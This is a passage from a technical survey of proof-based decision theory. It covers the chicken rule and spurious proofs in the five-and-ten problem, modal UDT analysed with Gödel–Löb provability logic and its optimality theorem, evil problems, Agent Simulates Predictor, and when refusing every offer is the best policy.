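The rule breaks the five-and-ten derivation at step 6. Steps 3 and 4 still hold, so if PA proves A() = 5, it also proves A() ≠ 10. But an agent with the chicken rule that checks action 10 first would then take 10. Assuming that PA proves A() = 5 therefore leads to A() = 10, and PA does not prove the implication □(A() = 5) → A() = 5 that Löb's theorem needs. The proofs based on the world's code remain, and no other proofs can conflict with them, by the argument of Lemma 2. The agent finds utilities of 5 and 10 for the two actions and takes the $10.

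A chicken rule would also protect the agent in Slepnev's example. By the code of U(), the utility is 10 if A(Q()) ≠ 1, but X implies that it is then at most 5. A proof of X would therefore yield a proof that A(Q()) = 1, which rules out action 2, and an agent with the rule would then take action 2. So a sound theory cannot prove X for such an agent, and Q has no proof to return.

One commenter on the 2011 post saw a more general use for the rule. Since a sound theory never refutes A() = a, adding A() = a as an axiom, for any action a, gives a consistent theory of what follows from that action. The commenter soon found this less exciting, because replacing the agent with an equivalent program that the theory cannot analyze would have much the same effect. But doing this by hand requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, which is what the proofs were meant to do.

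### Searching from the best outcome down

An agent can also avoid harmful spurious proofs without a separate chicken step. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts with the best outcome and takes the first action that PA proves will lead to it. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts with the outcome 10.

If the algorithm considers action 10 before action 5, it immediately finds a proof of A() = 10 → U() = 10 and takes the $10. PA can verify that this happens, so it proves A() ≠ 5 and therefore every conditional about taking 5. These proofs are spurious but harmless, because the agent has already found the best outcome. If the algorithm considers action 5 first, it looks for a proof of A() = 5 → U() = 10. Taking 5 yields 5, so such a proof would imply A() ≠ 5, but finding it would make the agent take 5. PA is sound, so no such proof exists, and the algorithm moves on to action 10.

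The method works because acting on a spurious proof refutes it. A spurious proof that an action is bad can go uncontradicted, since it keeps the agent from taking the action. But a spurious proof that an action is excellent would lead the agent to take it, and the proof relies on the agent not doing so. The lower-bound rule has the same protection. If the agent could prove that it would not choose a policy, that policy would have the highest possible guarantee, so the agent would choose it.

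Slepnev uses a similar procedure in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2014), where the agent collects all provable conditionals and acts on the one with the best outcome. This procedure has the same guarantee as Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm. A commenter concluded that an agent needs to eliminate only the "malignant" spurious conditionals.

This protection depends on the agent evaluating its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that always chooses Low, in a world where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. They ask their algorithm which action would be best for that agent. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it answers Med, because PA proves that the agent does not choose Med and therefore also proves that if the agent chooses Med, it gets 3. The algorithm's answer doesn't affect what the agent does, so nothing refutes the spurious proof.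 Soares and Fallenstein find this failure troubling, and they doubt that provable implication is the right way to formalize counterpossibles.

### Which search orders are safe

Benson-Tilsen asked exactly when the order of the search makes an agent choose badly. His agent has finitely many actions and an oracle for PA, and it tests the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order set in its code. He assumes that the utility depends only on which action the agent takes, not on how its code is written, and that PA proves the true utility of each action.

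He first shows that for each action the agent keeps either the true utility or the first utility it tests. PA proves the true one, so the search stops there at the latest. If it stops earlier, PA has proved two different utilities for the same action, and so has proved that the agent doesn't take it. PA then proves every conditional that assumes the action, including the first one the agent tests. Only the first position in the order therefore matters.

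With two actions, let b be the better and w the worse. The agent takes w exactly when w's true utility and the first utility tested for w are both higher than the first utility tested for b. To see that this condition is sufficient, suppose PA proves A() ≠ b. The agent then keeps the first utility tested for b, and whichever value it keeps for w is higher, so it does not take b. PA can formalize this argument, so by Löb's theorem it proves A() ≠ b, and the agent takes w. Benson-Tilsen proves the converse with a second Löbian argument and extends the result to any finite number of actions, where one pass through the list identifies the action the agent takes.

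The five-and-ten problem with possible utilities 0, 5 and 10 has nine combinations of first tests for the two actions. If ties go to action 10, only two combinations fail, and both test 0 first for action 10 and a higher utility first for action 5. An agent without the chicken rule will therefore often do well by luck. Benson-Tilsen's main result concerns an order of tests that must work in every world of this kind.

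The agent can begin each search with a utility higher than any the world can produce, written ∞. PA proves A() = a → U() = ∞ only if it refutes A() = a, and the agent would then take some action that PA has refuted. Starting with ∞ is thus another form of the chicken rule, and it guarantees the best available utility. If the possible utilities have a maximum, the agent can start with that instead, as in the search from the best outcome down.

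Benson-Tilsen concludes that no other choice of first tests guarantees the best result. Take the action i with the lowest first test, and suppose that some possible utility y is higher than that test. In a world where another action k yields y, the agent will not take i, however much better i is. But i can be better only if some utility exceeds y, so there is a small exception when y is the maximum. For example, with two actions and utilities 0, 5 and 10, an agent is also safe if it tests 10 first for one action and 5 first for the other, provided that it breaks ties in favor of the latter.

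He describes the result as only slight evidence that agents with unlimited logical knowledge may have to limit what they know about themselves.

### Objections to the chicken rule

The rule as stated requires an oracle. A real program can check proofs only up to some length, and a refutation of one of its actions might be slightly longer. A limited rule can still work if the programmer knows that the sensible proofs have length at most L. Any conflicting proof no longer than L would combine with a sensible one into a refutation of the action slightly longer than 2L, so it is enough to apply the rule to proofs up to that length. But the programmer has to know L, and the limit is part of the agent's code, so raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent. Slepnev's 2012 agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits* finds its own limit, though its search is still impractical. It takes the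 first suitable set of proofs, of length L, and then applies the chicken rule up to a much greater length that grows quickly with L. When a reader asked why L + 1 would not be enough, the answer was that a conflicting proof might then have length L + 10, and it would be unclear why the slightly shorter proof should count as more natural.

Others object that the agent seems to embrace a contradiction, since it takes an action because it has proved that it won't. If the theory is sound, however, the agent never finds such a proof, so the rule works like a threat that never has to be carried out. Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent appears to sabotage its knowledge of itself, and he leaves open whether the agent would delete the rule if it could edit its own code.

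*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a related case. An agent pictures a number just before choosing it, and brain scans show that it is about to choose 5. Suppose the agent's theory includes enough about the scans to prove that the agent will not choose 10. An agent with the chicken rule then chooses 10, so the theory contained a false claim about the scans. If the theory leaves the scans out, the rule does not apply to them. The rule does not determine which evidence about itself the agent should accept as an axiom.

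A LessWrong post of March 2013 raised a more damaging problem with the order in which the rule checks the actions. Two agents of the 2011 type play the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects). They are identical except that the first checks for a refutation of "defect" before one of "cooperate", and the second does the reverse. Each would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but the first agent breaks down when they play each other.

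The reason is that PA has models in which PA is inconsistent. In such a model every sentence is provable, so each agent takes the first action it checks. The first agent defects and gets 3, and the second cooperates and gets 0. Whatever PA proves must also hold in these models, so the only utility PA could prove is 3 for the first agent's defection and 0 for the second agent's cooperation. The second agent therefore never chooses to cooperate, since defecting yields at least 1. But a proof that defecting yields 3 would make the first agent defect, and by soundness the second would then have to cooperate, which it never does. So PA proves no utility for the first agent's defection, and the agent cannot compare its actions by their proven utilities.

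Slepnev had claimed success only for identical players, and the discussion of his 2011 post had already described non-identical algorithms as a difficult case. Agents that check their actions in the same order avoid this failure. It is still awkward that this order can decide whether two nearly identical agents cooperate, since the rule never fires and the order therefore never affects behavior directly.

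The last objection is that the rule doesn't explain which counterfactuals are correct. Slepnev wrote that nobody could say exactly what separates a "silly" one from a "serious" one. One can reply that an agent only needs to rank its actions correctly. Demski and Garrabrant note that a person sure of taking the $10 might think "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5, which is an absurd prediction but still leads the person to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant nevertheless reject the conclusion that counterfactuals are merely subjective, because intelligent agents evidently do something, not yet formalized, that lets them make good decisions.

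The reply also fails in some worlds, because the chicken rule can itself produce a wrong ranking. Suppose action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Let C be the sentence "if A() = 1, then PA proves A() ≠ 1". PA can reason as follows:

1. Assume that PA proves C, and that A() = 1.
2. If the agent took action 1 because of the chicken rule, PA proves A() ≠ 1.
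3. Otherwise the agent found a proof that action 1 yields more than 0. By the assumption, PA also proves that action 1 yields 0. Together these proofs refute A() = 1, so again PA proves A() ≠ 1.
4. PA therefore proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

It follows that PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2. PA proves exactly one utility for each action, so the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. Yet if PA is sound, it does not prove A() ≠ 1 for an agent with the chicken rule, and the condition that would reduce the utility of action 1 to 0 is false. A program that returned 1 would get 10.

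## The rule in provability logic, and when it is optimal

Each example so far needed its own argument about what PA can and cannot prove. If the agent and the world are simple enough, a routine calculation can replace these arguments. The calculation uses provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a modal logic for investigating what theories of arithmetic can express about their own provability. The calculation also helps show when the agent does as well as any other program could.

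### Gödel–Löb logic

Gödel–Löb logic (GL) is propositional logic with the box added. Its formulas are built from letters that stand for arbitrary sentences, ⊤ for truth, ⊥ for contradiction, the usual connectives, and □. It has no numbers and no way to write "for all". A formula without letters, such as ¬□⊥, is called closed and translates into a single sentence of arithmetic. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the letters with sentences of arithmetic. Anyone who knows how PA behaves can therefore reason in GL without memorizing its axioms.

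*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how a program becomes a formula. The world returns 10 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Write A for "the agent takes action 1" and U for "the utility is 10". From the code of the two programs, PA proves

A ↔ □(A → U) and U ↔ A.

Replacing U by A gives A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A, so the right-hand side is true and the agent takes action 1.

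In harder cases A remains inside the box, and the equation defines A in terms of what PA can prove about A. A self-referential equation might have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or more than one, as with p ↔ p. GL rules out both if the formula is modalized, meaning that every occurrence of p on the right-hand side is inside a box.

**Fixed-point theorem.** If F(p) is modalized in p and contains no other letters, there is a closed formula H such that GL proves H ↔ F(H). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent.

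The theorem also holds for several equations at once. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proves that the uniqueness extends to sentences of arithmetic. The sentence "the agent takes action 1" satisfies the same equation as H, so PA proves that the two are equivalent, and we can determine whether the agent takes action 1 by finding out whether H is true.

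The world runs the agent, so the agent can't run the world and can only search for proofs about it. The agent's formulas are therefore always modalized, while the world's formulas may mention the agent's action outside boxes.

### Evaluation by rank

One can find the truth value of a closed formula by evaluating it at ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on. At every rank ⊤ is true, ⊥ is false, and the connectives work as usual. The box looks downward:

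**□X is true at rank n if X is true at every rank below n.**

There are no ranks below 0, so every □X is true at rank 0, even □⊥. The actual truth value of a formula is the one it has at all large ranks, and PA proves a formula exactly when it is true at every rank. (Both facts assume that PA is sound.)

| Formula | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
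| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| G, where G ↔ ¬□G | false | true | true | true |

The third row, the consistency of PA, is true at large ranks but false at rank 0, so it is true but PA does not prove it. The fourth row, "PA proves its own consistency", matches the first row, "PA is inconsistent", at every rank, so PA proves that the two are equivalent. The last row is Gödel's sentence. It refers to itself, but its value at each rank depends only on its values at lower ranks, so one can fill in the row from left to right. Any modalized equation can be solved this way, so each has exactly one solution.

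Löb's theorem becomes an ordinary induction on rank. Suppose □X → X is true at every rank. At rank 0, □X is true, so X is true. At rank 1, □X is true because X is true at rank 0, so X is true at rank 1 too, and so on for every higher rank.

The ranks correspond to models of PA. Rank 0 gives the truth values in models where PA is inconsistent, so everything is provable. At rank 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At rank n, the axioms of PA+n are true but PA+n is inconsistent. If PA is sound, all these theories are consistent, so no rank describes the actual situation. Each formula's truth value still settles, because □X can change only once as the rank rises, from true to false. A formula with k different boxed parts has its final value from rank k onward. Barasz and colleagues mention in a footnote the underlying result that the models of GL correspond to chains of this kind.

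The axiom that PA+n adds to PA is true from rank n onward and false below it. PA+n therefore proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at rank n and every higher rank. So every true closed formula is provable in PA+n for some n.

### Modal UDT

Modal UDT is proof-based UDT written in this language. Benja Fallenstein's version from 2014 runs the same search as Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm, but in PA plus an extra axiom φ, a closed formula of GL. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome j, checks the actions in order. It takes the first action i for which PA+φ proves "I take action i → outcome j". If the search finds nothing, it takes a default action.

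PA+φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X, so □(φ → X) expresses "PA+φ proves X" and the extra axiom needs no new symbol. The actions can be whole policies, and an outcome can be an expected utility, such as the $4,950 in counterfactual mugging.

In Newcomb's problem, let A mean "the agent takes one box", and let φ be ⊤, so that the agent searches the proofs of PA. The outcomes from best to worst are $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0. The prediction always matches the choice, so nobody gets $1,001,000, and a proof that some action leads to it amounts to a proof that the agent does not take that action. The search runs as follows:

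1. If PA proves ¬A, take one box.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves A, take both boxes.
3. Otherwise, take one box, because PA proves that this yields $1,000,000.

So A ↔ □¬A ∨ ¬□A, and the ranks give the answer.

| Rank | □¬A | □A | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true (one box) |
| 1 | false | true | false (both boxes) |
| 2 and above | false | false | true (one box) |

The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Since A is false at rank 1, neither PA nor PA+1 proves that the agent will take one box, but PA+2 does. The same is true of Slepnev and Nesov's 2011 agent. Steps 1 and 2 work like a chicken rule, although the program has no separate instruction for one.

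GL is decidable, so a computer can do such calculations. Two members of Barasz's group had already written a program that works out how proof-searching players treat each other in a prisoner's dilemma. In February 2015 Fallenstein and Soares extended it to modal UDT, whose search takes only a few lines of Haskell code. They tried it on a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent takes one box, and doesn't run the agent. According to the program, modal UDT takes its default action, whatever that is. Fallenstein and Soares had earlier proved a different result on a whiteboard, and they found a mistake when they checked that proof.

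A calculation by hand confirms the program's answer:

| Rank | Choice | Best provable claim at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one box | one box yields $1,001,000 (everything is provable) |
| 1 and 2 | both boxes | both boxes yield $1,001,000 |
| 3 | one box | one box yields $1,000,000 |
| 4 and above | default | none |

Since the agent takes both boxes at rank 1, PA does not prove that it takes one, and the closed box stays empty. The agent gets $1,000 if its default is to take both boxes and nothing if its default is to take one. A program that always takes one box gets $1,000,000, because PA proves that it does. If the agent searches for proofs in PA+n instead, the table only moves up by n ranks.

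### The optimality theorem

Modal UDT thus solves a version of Newcomb's problem in which the payoff depends only on what the agent does, but fails a version in which the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent. In the second version, two agents that both take one box can receive different payoffs. For example, suppose one agent always takes one box and another does so only if PA is consistent. Both take one box, but PA proves this only of the first agent, so Omega fills the box only for that agent.

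A decision problem here is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with places for the formulas that describe the agent's action. PA must prove that exactly one outcome occurs. The problem is **provably extensional** if PA proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. In symbols, with a and b for the actions of two agents and P for the outcome, GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

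This certainly holds if the agent's action never appears inside a box. The problem may still contain boxes about other things, such as whether PA is consistent, so it can be hard to work out which action leads to which outcome.

By the optimality theorem, for every provably extensional problem there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ, gets the best outcome any agent gets on that problem.

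Fallenstein published the proof in 2014, after working with Kenny Easwaran and Soares to prove a similar result for bounded proofs. "Any agent" means any list of closed formulas, one for each action, where PA proves that exactly one of the formulas is true.

1. For each action i, let f(i) be the outcome for a program that always takes i. By extensionality, every agent that takes i gets f(i). Let j\* be the best of these outcomes and i\* an action that leads to it. No agent can do better than j\*.
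2. Let φ state, for every action i, that a program that always takes i gets f(i). This is a true closed formula.
3. PA proves that if modal UDT takes i\*, it gets the same outcome as a program that always takes i\*. With φ, it follows that this outcome is j\*. So PA+φ proves "I take action i\* → outcome j\*".
4. The search therefore stops at i\* and j\* at the latest. Suppose it stops at action i and outcome j, where j is at least as good as j\*. The agent then takes i. PA+φ is sound, so the conditional it has proved is true, and the agent gets j.
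5. No agent does better than j\*, so j is j\*.

The axiom φ in this proof amounts to telling the agent the solution. A reader suggested a version that requires less. A modal decision theory is any rule whose actions are given by modalized formulas about the world. Modal UDT is one, and so is "always take action 1".

The **comparison theorem** applies to any modal decision theory T and any provably extensional problem. If φ is true, and PA+φ proves which action T takes on the problem and which outcome T gets, then modal UDT searching PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as T's.

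Suppose T takes i and gets j. By extensionality, PA+φ can derive "I take action i → outcome j" from this fact about T. The search stops there unless it has already found something at least as good. As in step 4, soundness then guarantees that the agent gets the outcome the search found. PA+φ does not have to determine what any other action would lead to.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, one of Barasz's co-authors, then removed the special axioms. Every true closed formula is provable in PA+n for some n, and the φ of the optimality theorem is such a formula. **So for every provably extensional problem, there is a number n₀ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome when it searches for proofs in PA+n with n at least n₀.** Beyond the problem's source code, an agent therefore needs only a strong enough assumption of consistency. We can always set n₀ to the number of different boxed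 parts in φ. Fallenstein also checked that the result holds for a version of modal UDT with an explicit chicken rule.

A small example shows why PA alone may not be enough. Action 1 earns $10 if PA is consistent and nothing otherwise; action 2 earns $10 if PA is inconsistent and nothing otherwise. If PA were inconsistent, the search would succeed at once and the agent would take action 1. PA can verify this, so it proves that if the agent takes action 2, then PA is consistent and the agent earns nothing. The ranks show that PA proves none of the other three conditionals about the two actions. The agent therefore takes action 2 based on a proof that it will earn nothing. If it searches PA+1 instead, it immediately proves that action 1 earns $10.

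### Evil problems

The required strength n₀ depends on the problem, and no single n works for all of them. A LessWrong user, drnickbone, gave the argument in words, and Fallenstein put it into provability logic. For any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, one can build a problem that works as follows:

1. Work out which action T takes on this very problem.
2. If the agent takes the same action, give it the second-best outcome.
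3. If the agent takes any other action, give it the best outcome.

The description is circular, but the fixed-point theorem gives a formula B for what T does. The actual agent's action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably extensional. T necessarily gets the second-best outcome, while a program that always takes some other action gets the best.

For modal UDT searching PA with two actions, "T takes action 1" has the same equation as taking one box in Newcomb's problem, B ↔ □¬B ∨ ¬□B. So T takes action 1, and PA+2 proves it. By the optimality theorem, modal UDT searching PA+2 takes action 2 on this problem and gets the best outcome. But there is another evil problem for the agent that uses PA+2, and the same is true for each stronger theory PA+n.

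One commenter thought such problems involve a computational trick. On this view, the program that beats T must in effect have information about what T does, and working that out takes longer than T takes to decide. The program wins because of this information, and T would do equally well if given it. The comparison theorem supports this, since modal UDT matches any rival on a provably extensional problem once its theory can prove what the rival does. Accepting the commenter's standard still means giving up the hope of one fixed agent that is best on every problem.

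Whether T made a mistake also depends on what we compare it with. A different program in T's place can do better. But if T itself had chosen the other action, it seems the prediction would have matched that action too, and T would still have received the second-best outcome. By this second comparison, T made no mistake. The optimality theorem uses the first comparison, which has a clear mathematical meaning. The second needs an account of what would follow if T did something it provably does not do.

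Barasz and colleagues found a similar limit without designing a problem around one particular agent. They study modal agents, which play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code and decide by searching for proofs. A simple example is FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots play, each cooperates exactly when the other's cooperation is provable, so both cooperate at every rank.

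WaitFairBot is a slower variant of FairBot with a number K in its code. It cooperates only if the axiom added in PA+(K+1) is true and PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against a player that always defects will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot. Barasz and colleagues omitted the proof for reasons of length but sketched the following argument. At every rank up to K, WaitFairBot defects against everyone, so at rank K the opponent responds as it would to a player that always defects. If K is large enough for that response to have settled, the opponent defects at rank K. PA+K then cannot prove that the opponent cooperates, so WaitFairBot defects at every rank.

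### Worlds that search for proofs about the agent

The theorem does not apply when the world's outcome depends on proofs about the agent in a way that PA cannot show to be extensional. In the last example of the section on spurious proofs, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. If PA is sound, every agent that takes action 1 gets 10, so the payoff depends only on the action. But PA cannot prove this, because it cannot prove its own consistency. A modal UDT agent that searches PA+1 takes action 1 and gets 10, but it fails on the same problem with PA+1 in place of PA.

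For some pairs of problems, no modal decision theory wins in both, even though simple programs win in either. Suppose one world rewards the agent if PA proves that it takes action 1, and another rewards it if PA proves that it takes action 2. A modal decision theory refers to the world only inside boxes, and every box is true at rank 0, so at that rank it takes the same action in both worlds. PA proves only what is true at every rank, so it cannot prove both that the agent takes action 1 in the first world and that it takes action 2 in the second. If the worlds use PA+100 instead, an agent can win in both by taking one action when its proof search succeeds and the other when it fails. In the discussion of *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, a commenter conjectures that with N actions and N such worlds using PA+M, some decision theory wins in all of them exactly when M is at least N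 − 1.

The post concerns escalating modal UDT, which moves to the next theory on the ladder after each failed search. The later theories can prove that the earlier searches failed, which ordinary modal UDT cannot do. Patrick LaVictoire had conjectured, incorrectly on both counts, that a predictor using a theory higher than any the agent uses would always predict the agent correctly, and that the agent would choose the action that is best if the prediction is correct.

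The post argues against the claim about prediction by describing a world with two actions. Action 2 yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, and 0 otherwise. The agent looks first for a proof that action 1 yields 10. If it found one, it would take action 1, and PA+100 would have falsely proved that it takes action 2. Assuming soundness, it finds no such proof, so it goes on to prove that action 2 yields 5, and takes action 2.

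PA+100 cannot prove that the agent does so. At rank 100, PA+100 is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the agent takes action 2. PA also proves at that rank that PA+100 proves this, so the agent finds its proof that action 1 yields 10 and takes action 1. Continuing the calculation shows that the agent takes action 1 up to rank 101 and action 2 from rank 102. PA+102 therefore predicts the agent's action correctly, but a larger number in the world's code would only move the change to a higher rank.

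In the other counterexample, action 2 again yields 5, but action 1 yields 10 unless PA+100 proves that the agent takes action 2, in which case action 1 yields 0. To prove that action 1 yields 10, the agent would need a theory that proves PA+100 is consistent. Its early searches use weaker theories, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. Here PA+100 does prove which action the agent takes, yet a program that always takes action 1 gets 10. Starting with PA+101 would solve this particular problem.

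The post suggests that a reliable predictor could use PA with every true Π₁ sentence as an extra axiom. A Π₁ sentence states that every number has some property that a computer can check, such as "no number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA+100". These axioms include the consistency of every PA+n, so the theory is not limited to any rank. However, no computer can list them all, and using them amounts to having a halting oracle.

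### Agent Simulates Predictor

On the ladder, one theory is simply stronger than another, but in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, the two sides have different advantages. The predictor can reason about the agent in general terms but has too little computing power to run it. The agent has enough power to run the predictor, so it can work out whether the closed box is full. Whichever answer it gets, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. The predictor foresees this reasoning and leaves the box empty.

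*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a version with proofs. One side can use proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but only up to some large length N. The other has an oracle for PA and can use proofs of any length. ZFC is much stronger than PA and proves that PA is sound. The outcome depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the oracle.

**The agent uses ZFC and Omega uses PA.** Omega fills the closed box if PA proves that the agent takes one box. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove whatever the agent does by tracing the computation. ZFC also proves that everything PA proves is true. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does.

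1. By this fact, ZFC has a short proof that Omega's prediction is correct, and hence that taking one box yields $1,000,000.
2. ZFC cannot prove that any action yields $1,001,000, or that taking both boxes yields $1,000,000, unless it is inconsistent.
3. The agent takes one box. PA proves this, and Omega fills the box.

The agent cannot simulate Omega here, but it trusts Omega's prediction with good reason. If the agent and Omega swap methods, the agent fails.

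**The agent uses PA and Omega uses ZFC.** Omega now fills the box if it finds a ZFC proof of length at most N that the agent takes one box.

1. Omega's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,000. A sound theory supports no better outcome for the agent to act on, so it takes both again.
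4. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and it can carry out steps 1 to 3 in a short proof without knowing what Omega's search will find. Omega finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent gets $1,000, while a program that always takes one box would get $1,000,000, because ZFC quickly proves that the program takes one box. The agent does not get the million because it can work out what Omega has done.

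The failure doesn't depend on a careful choice of the length N. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* uses an idea of Jessica Taylor's to remove the length limits. It replaces the two methods with ZFC plus a halting oracle, and PA plus all true Π₁ sentences, which requires an oracle of the next level. The agent still takes one box when it has ZFC and both boxes when it has the stronger oracle.

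One proposed change to the problem would make Omega resemble FairBot by having it look only for short proofs that the agent takes one box, and fill the box exactly when it finds one. A commenter replied that UDT would still take both boxes, because FairBot-style mutual cooperation requires both sides to look only for the cooperative proof. Modal UDT first looks for a proof that an action yields the best outcome, $1,001,000. The version that Fallenstein and Soares tested by computer, where Omega and the agent both use PA, fails for a similar reason. At rank 1 the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, which prevents PA from ever proving that the agent takes one box.

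### Whether these are fair tests

When a decision theory loses on a problem, the theory may be faulty, or the problem may be unfair in Slepnev's sense. An example of an unfair problem is a world that gives money only to programs that choose the alphabetically first option. Defenders of Newcomb's problem say it is fair because the prediction depends only on the agent's decision, not on how the agent reaches it.

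*Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* grants this for the ordinary Newcomb's problem but argues that it does not hold for agent simulates predictor. Omega can predict the agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the payoff depends on the algorithm as well as the decision. A program that always takes one box gets the million, but a program that takes one box after a computation too long for Omega to follow in its proofs finds the box empty. The two programs make the same choice but receive different amounts, so the problem is not extensional and the optimality theorem does not apply.

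Others take a middle position. One commenter says the problem does depend on the agent's computation, but less arbitrarily than the alphabetical one does. A strategy based on general reasoning is transparent to the predictor, but one based on simulating the predictor is opaque to it. Another commenter imagines a long series of such games in which both sides know the results of all earlier games. A predictor that learns from these results would eventually expect whatever the agent regularly does, regardless of the agent's source code. Only the agent's policy would then matter over the whole series, as a fair problem requires. This defense doesn't apply to the proof-based version, because the predictor there doesn't learn from experience.

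One can also argue that the agent is right to take both boxes. Its theory, PA, does not prove that Omega's theory is consistent, so the agent has no reason to think that Omega's prediction would have matched a different choice. This defense appears in the discussion of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, along with a worry about the result. PA proves that taking one box yields $0, but not that it yields $1,000,000. If PA proved both claims or neither, the agent would at least have a sign that its counterfactuals were unreliable.

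The theorem doesn't cover this problem because the problem is unfair, but a predictor that reasons about an agent without running it is not unusual. Any predictor with limited resources will predict some programs better than others. The agent may even be able to prove that using long proofs will leave it with only $1,000. A program that took this result into account could stop its search early and take one box, but proof-based UDT can't, because its rule requires it to act on the best consequence it proves, however long the proof.

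## When the best policy refuses every deal

In some decision problems, the best policy is to turn down every offer, even those that look profitable when they arrive. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an encyclopedia entry, describes updateless agents as refusing bad bargains and resisting simple forms of blackmail. A proof-based agent behaves this way only if its theory proves that refusing leads to a better outcome. Three invented examples show what this requires.

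### Three offers and a reward for refusing them all

An agent can accept or refuse each of three offers, worth 1, 2 and 3. If it refuses all three, it gets 10. A policy specifies whether to accept or refuse each offer, so there are eight policies, and PA proves the value of each from the code of the world. Refusing everything yields 10, accepting everything yields 6, and every other policy yields less than 6. An agent that compares whole policies therefore refuses all three offers.

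Now suppose the agent decides on each offer separately, and PA proves nothing about its other two answers. Then the guarantee of an answer is its lowest value across all possible combinations of the other two answers.

| Offer | Guarantee of accepting | Guarantee of refusing | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| worth 1 | 1 (refuses the others) | 2 (accepts only the offer worth 2) | refuse |
| worth 2 | 2 (refuses the others) | 1 (accepts only the offer worth 1) | accept |
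| worth 3 | 3 (refuses the others) | 1 (accepts only the offer worth 1) | accept |

The agent gets 2 + 3 = 5. It refuses the first offer only because the worst outcome after refusing is 2 and the worst outcome after accepting is 1. The reward of 10 does not affect this choice. Since the agent accepts the other two offers, it would get 6 by accepting the first as well.

The guarantee of a single answer is the lowest guarantee of any policy that contains it, so the best whole policy guarantees at least as much as the best answer to any one offer. The difference is large here because refusing an offer brings the 10 only if the agent also refuses two others.

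Proofs about the agent's other two answers would help only if they showed that it refuses those offers. If PA proved this, the agent would compare 10 with the value of the remaining offer and refuse it. If PA proved that the agent accepts the other two, it would accept the third as well. Both patterns are consistent, but refusing all three offers yields 10 and accepting all three yields only 6. This is the weakness of UDT 1.0 again, with three answers to coordinate instead of two.

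Using probabilities does not remove the problem either. Suppose the agent thinks that it accepts each of the other offers with probability q, independently. Refusing an offer then loses the offer's value but gains 10(1 − q)² on average, because the agent gets the reward only if it also refuses the other two. With q = ½ the gain is 2.5, so the agent refuses the offers worth 1 and 2, accepts the offer worth 3, and ends up with 3, which is less than the worst-case agent gets. The agent using probabilities refuses everything only if q is below about 0.45.

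Deciding on each offer separately can work if the offers arrive one at a time and the agent remembers its answers. After two refusals, accepting the last offer gives 3 and refusing gives 10, so the agent refuses. If it can prove this in advance, it can also prove that refusing the second offer after refusing the first leads to 10, and therefore that refusing the first offer does too. This approach requires the agent to prove things about its own later choices, which comparing whole policies does not.

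### Two bets on an undecidable sentence

Let X be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes. One bet pays 3 if X is true and costs 1 if it is false. A second bet pays 3 if X is false and costs 1 if it is true. Each bet on its own guarantees only −1, and refusing it guarantees 0, so an agent offered just one of them refuses it.

If the agent can take both, exactly one of them wins, and PA proves that the pair yields 3 − 1 = 2. An agent that compares whole policies takes both bets. An agent that judges each bet by its own payoff refuses both and gets 0. (An agent that decides separately but counts its total winnings faces a tie if it can prove nothing about its other answer. Accepting one bet guarantees −1, because it might refuse the other, and refusing it also guarantees −1, because it might accept the other and lose.)

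Refusing both bets is a mistake whatever the agent believes about X. If p is the probability of X, the first bet is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, and the second is worth 3 − 4p. These always add up to 2, so no value of p makes it best to refuse both. Refusing just the first bet is reasonable if p is below ¼.

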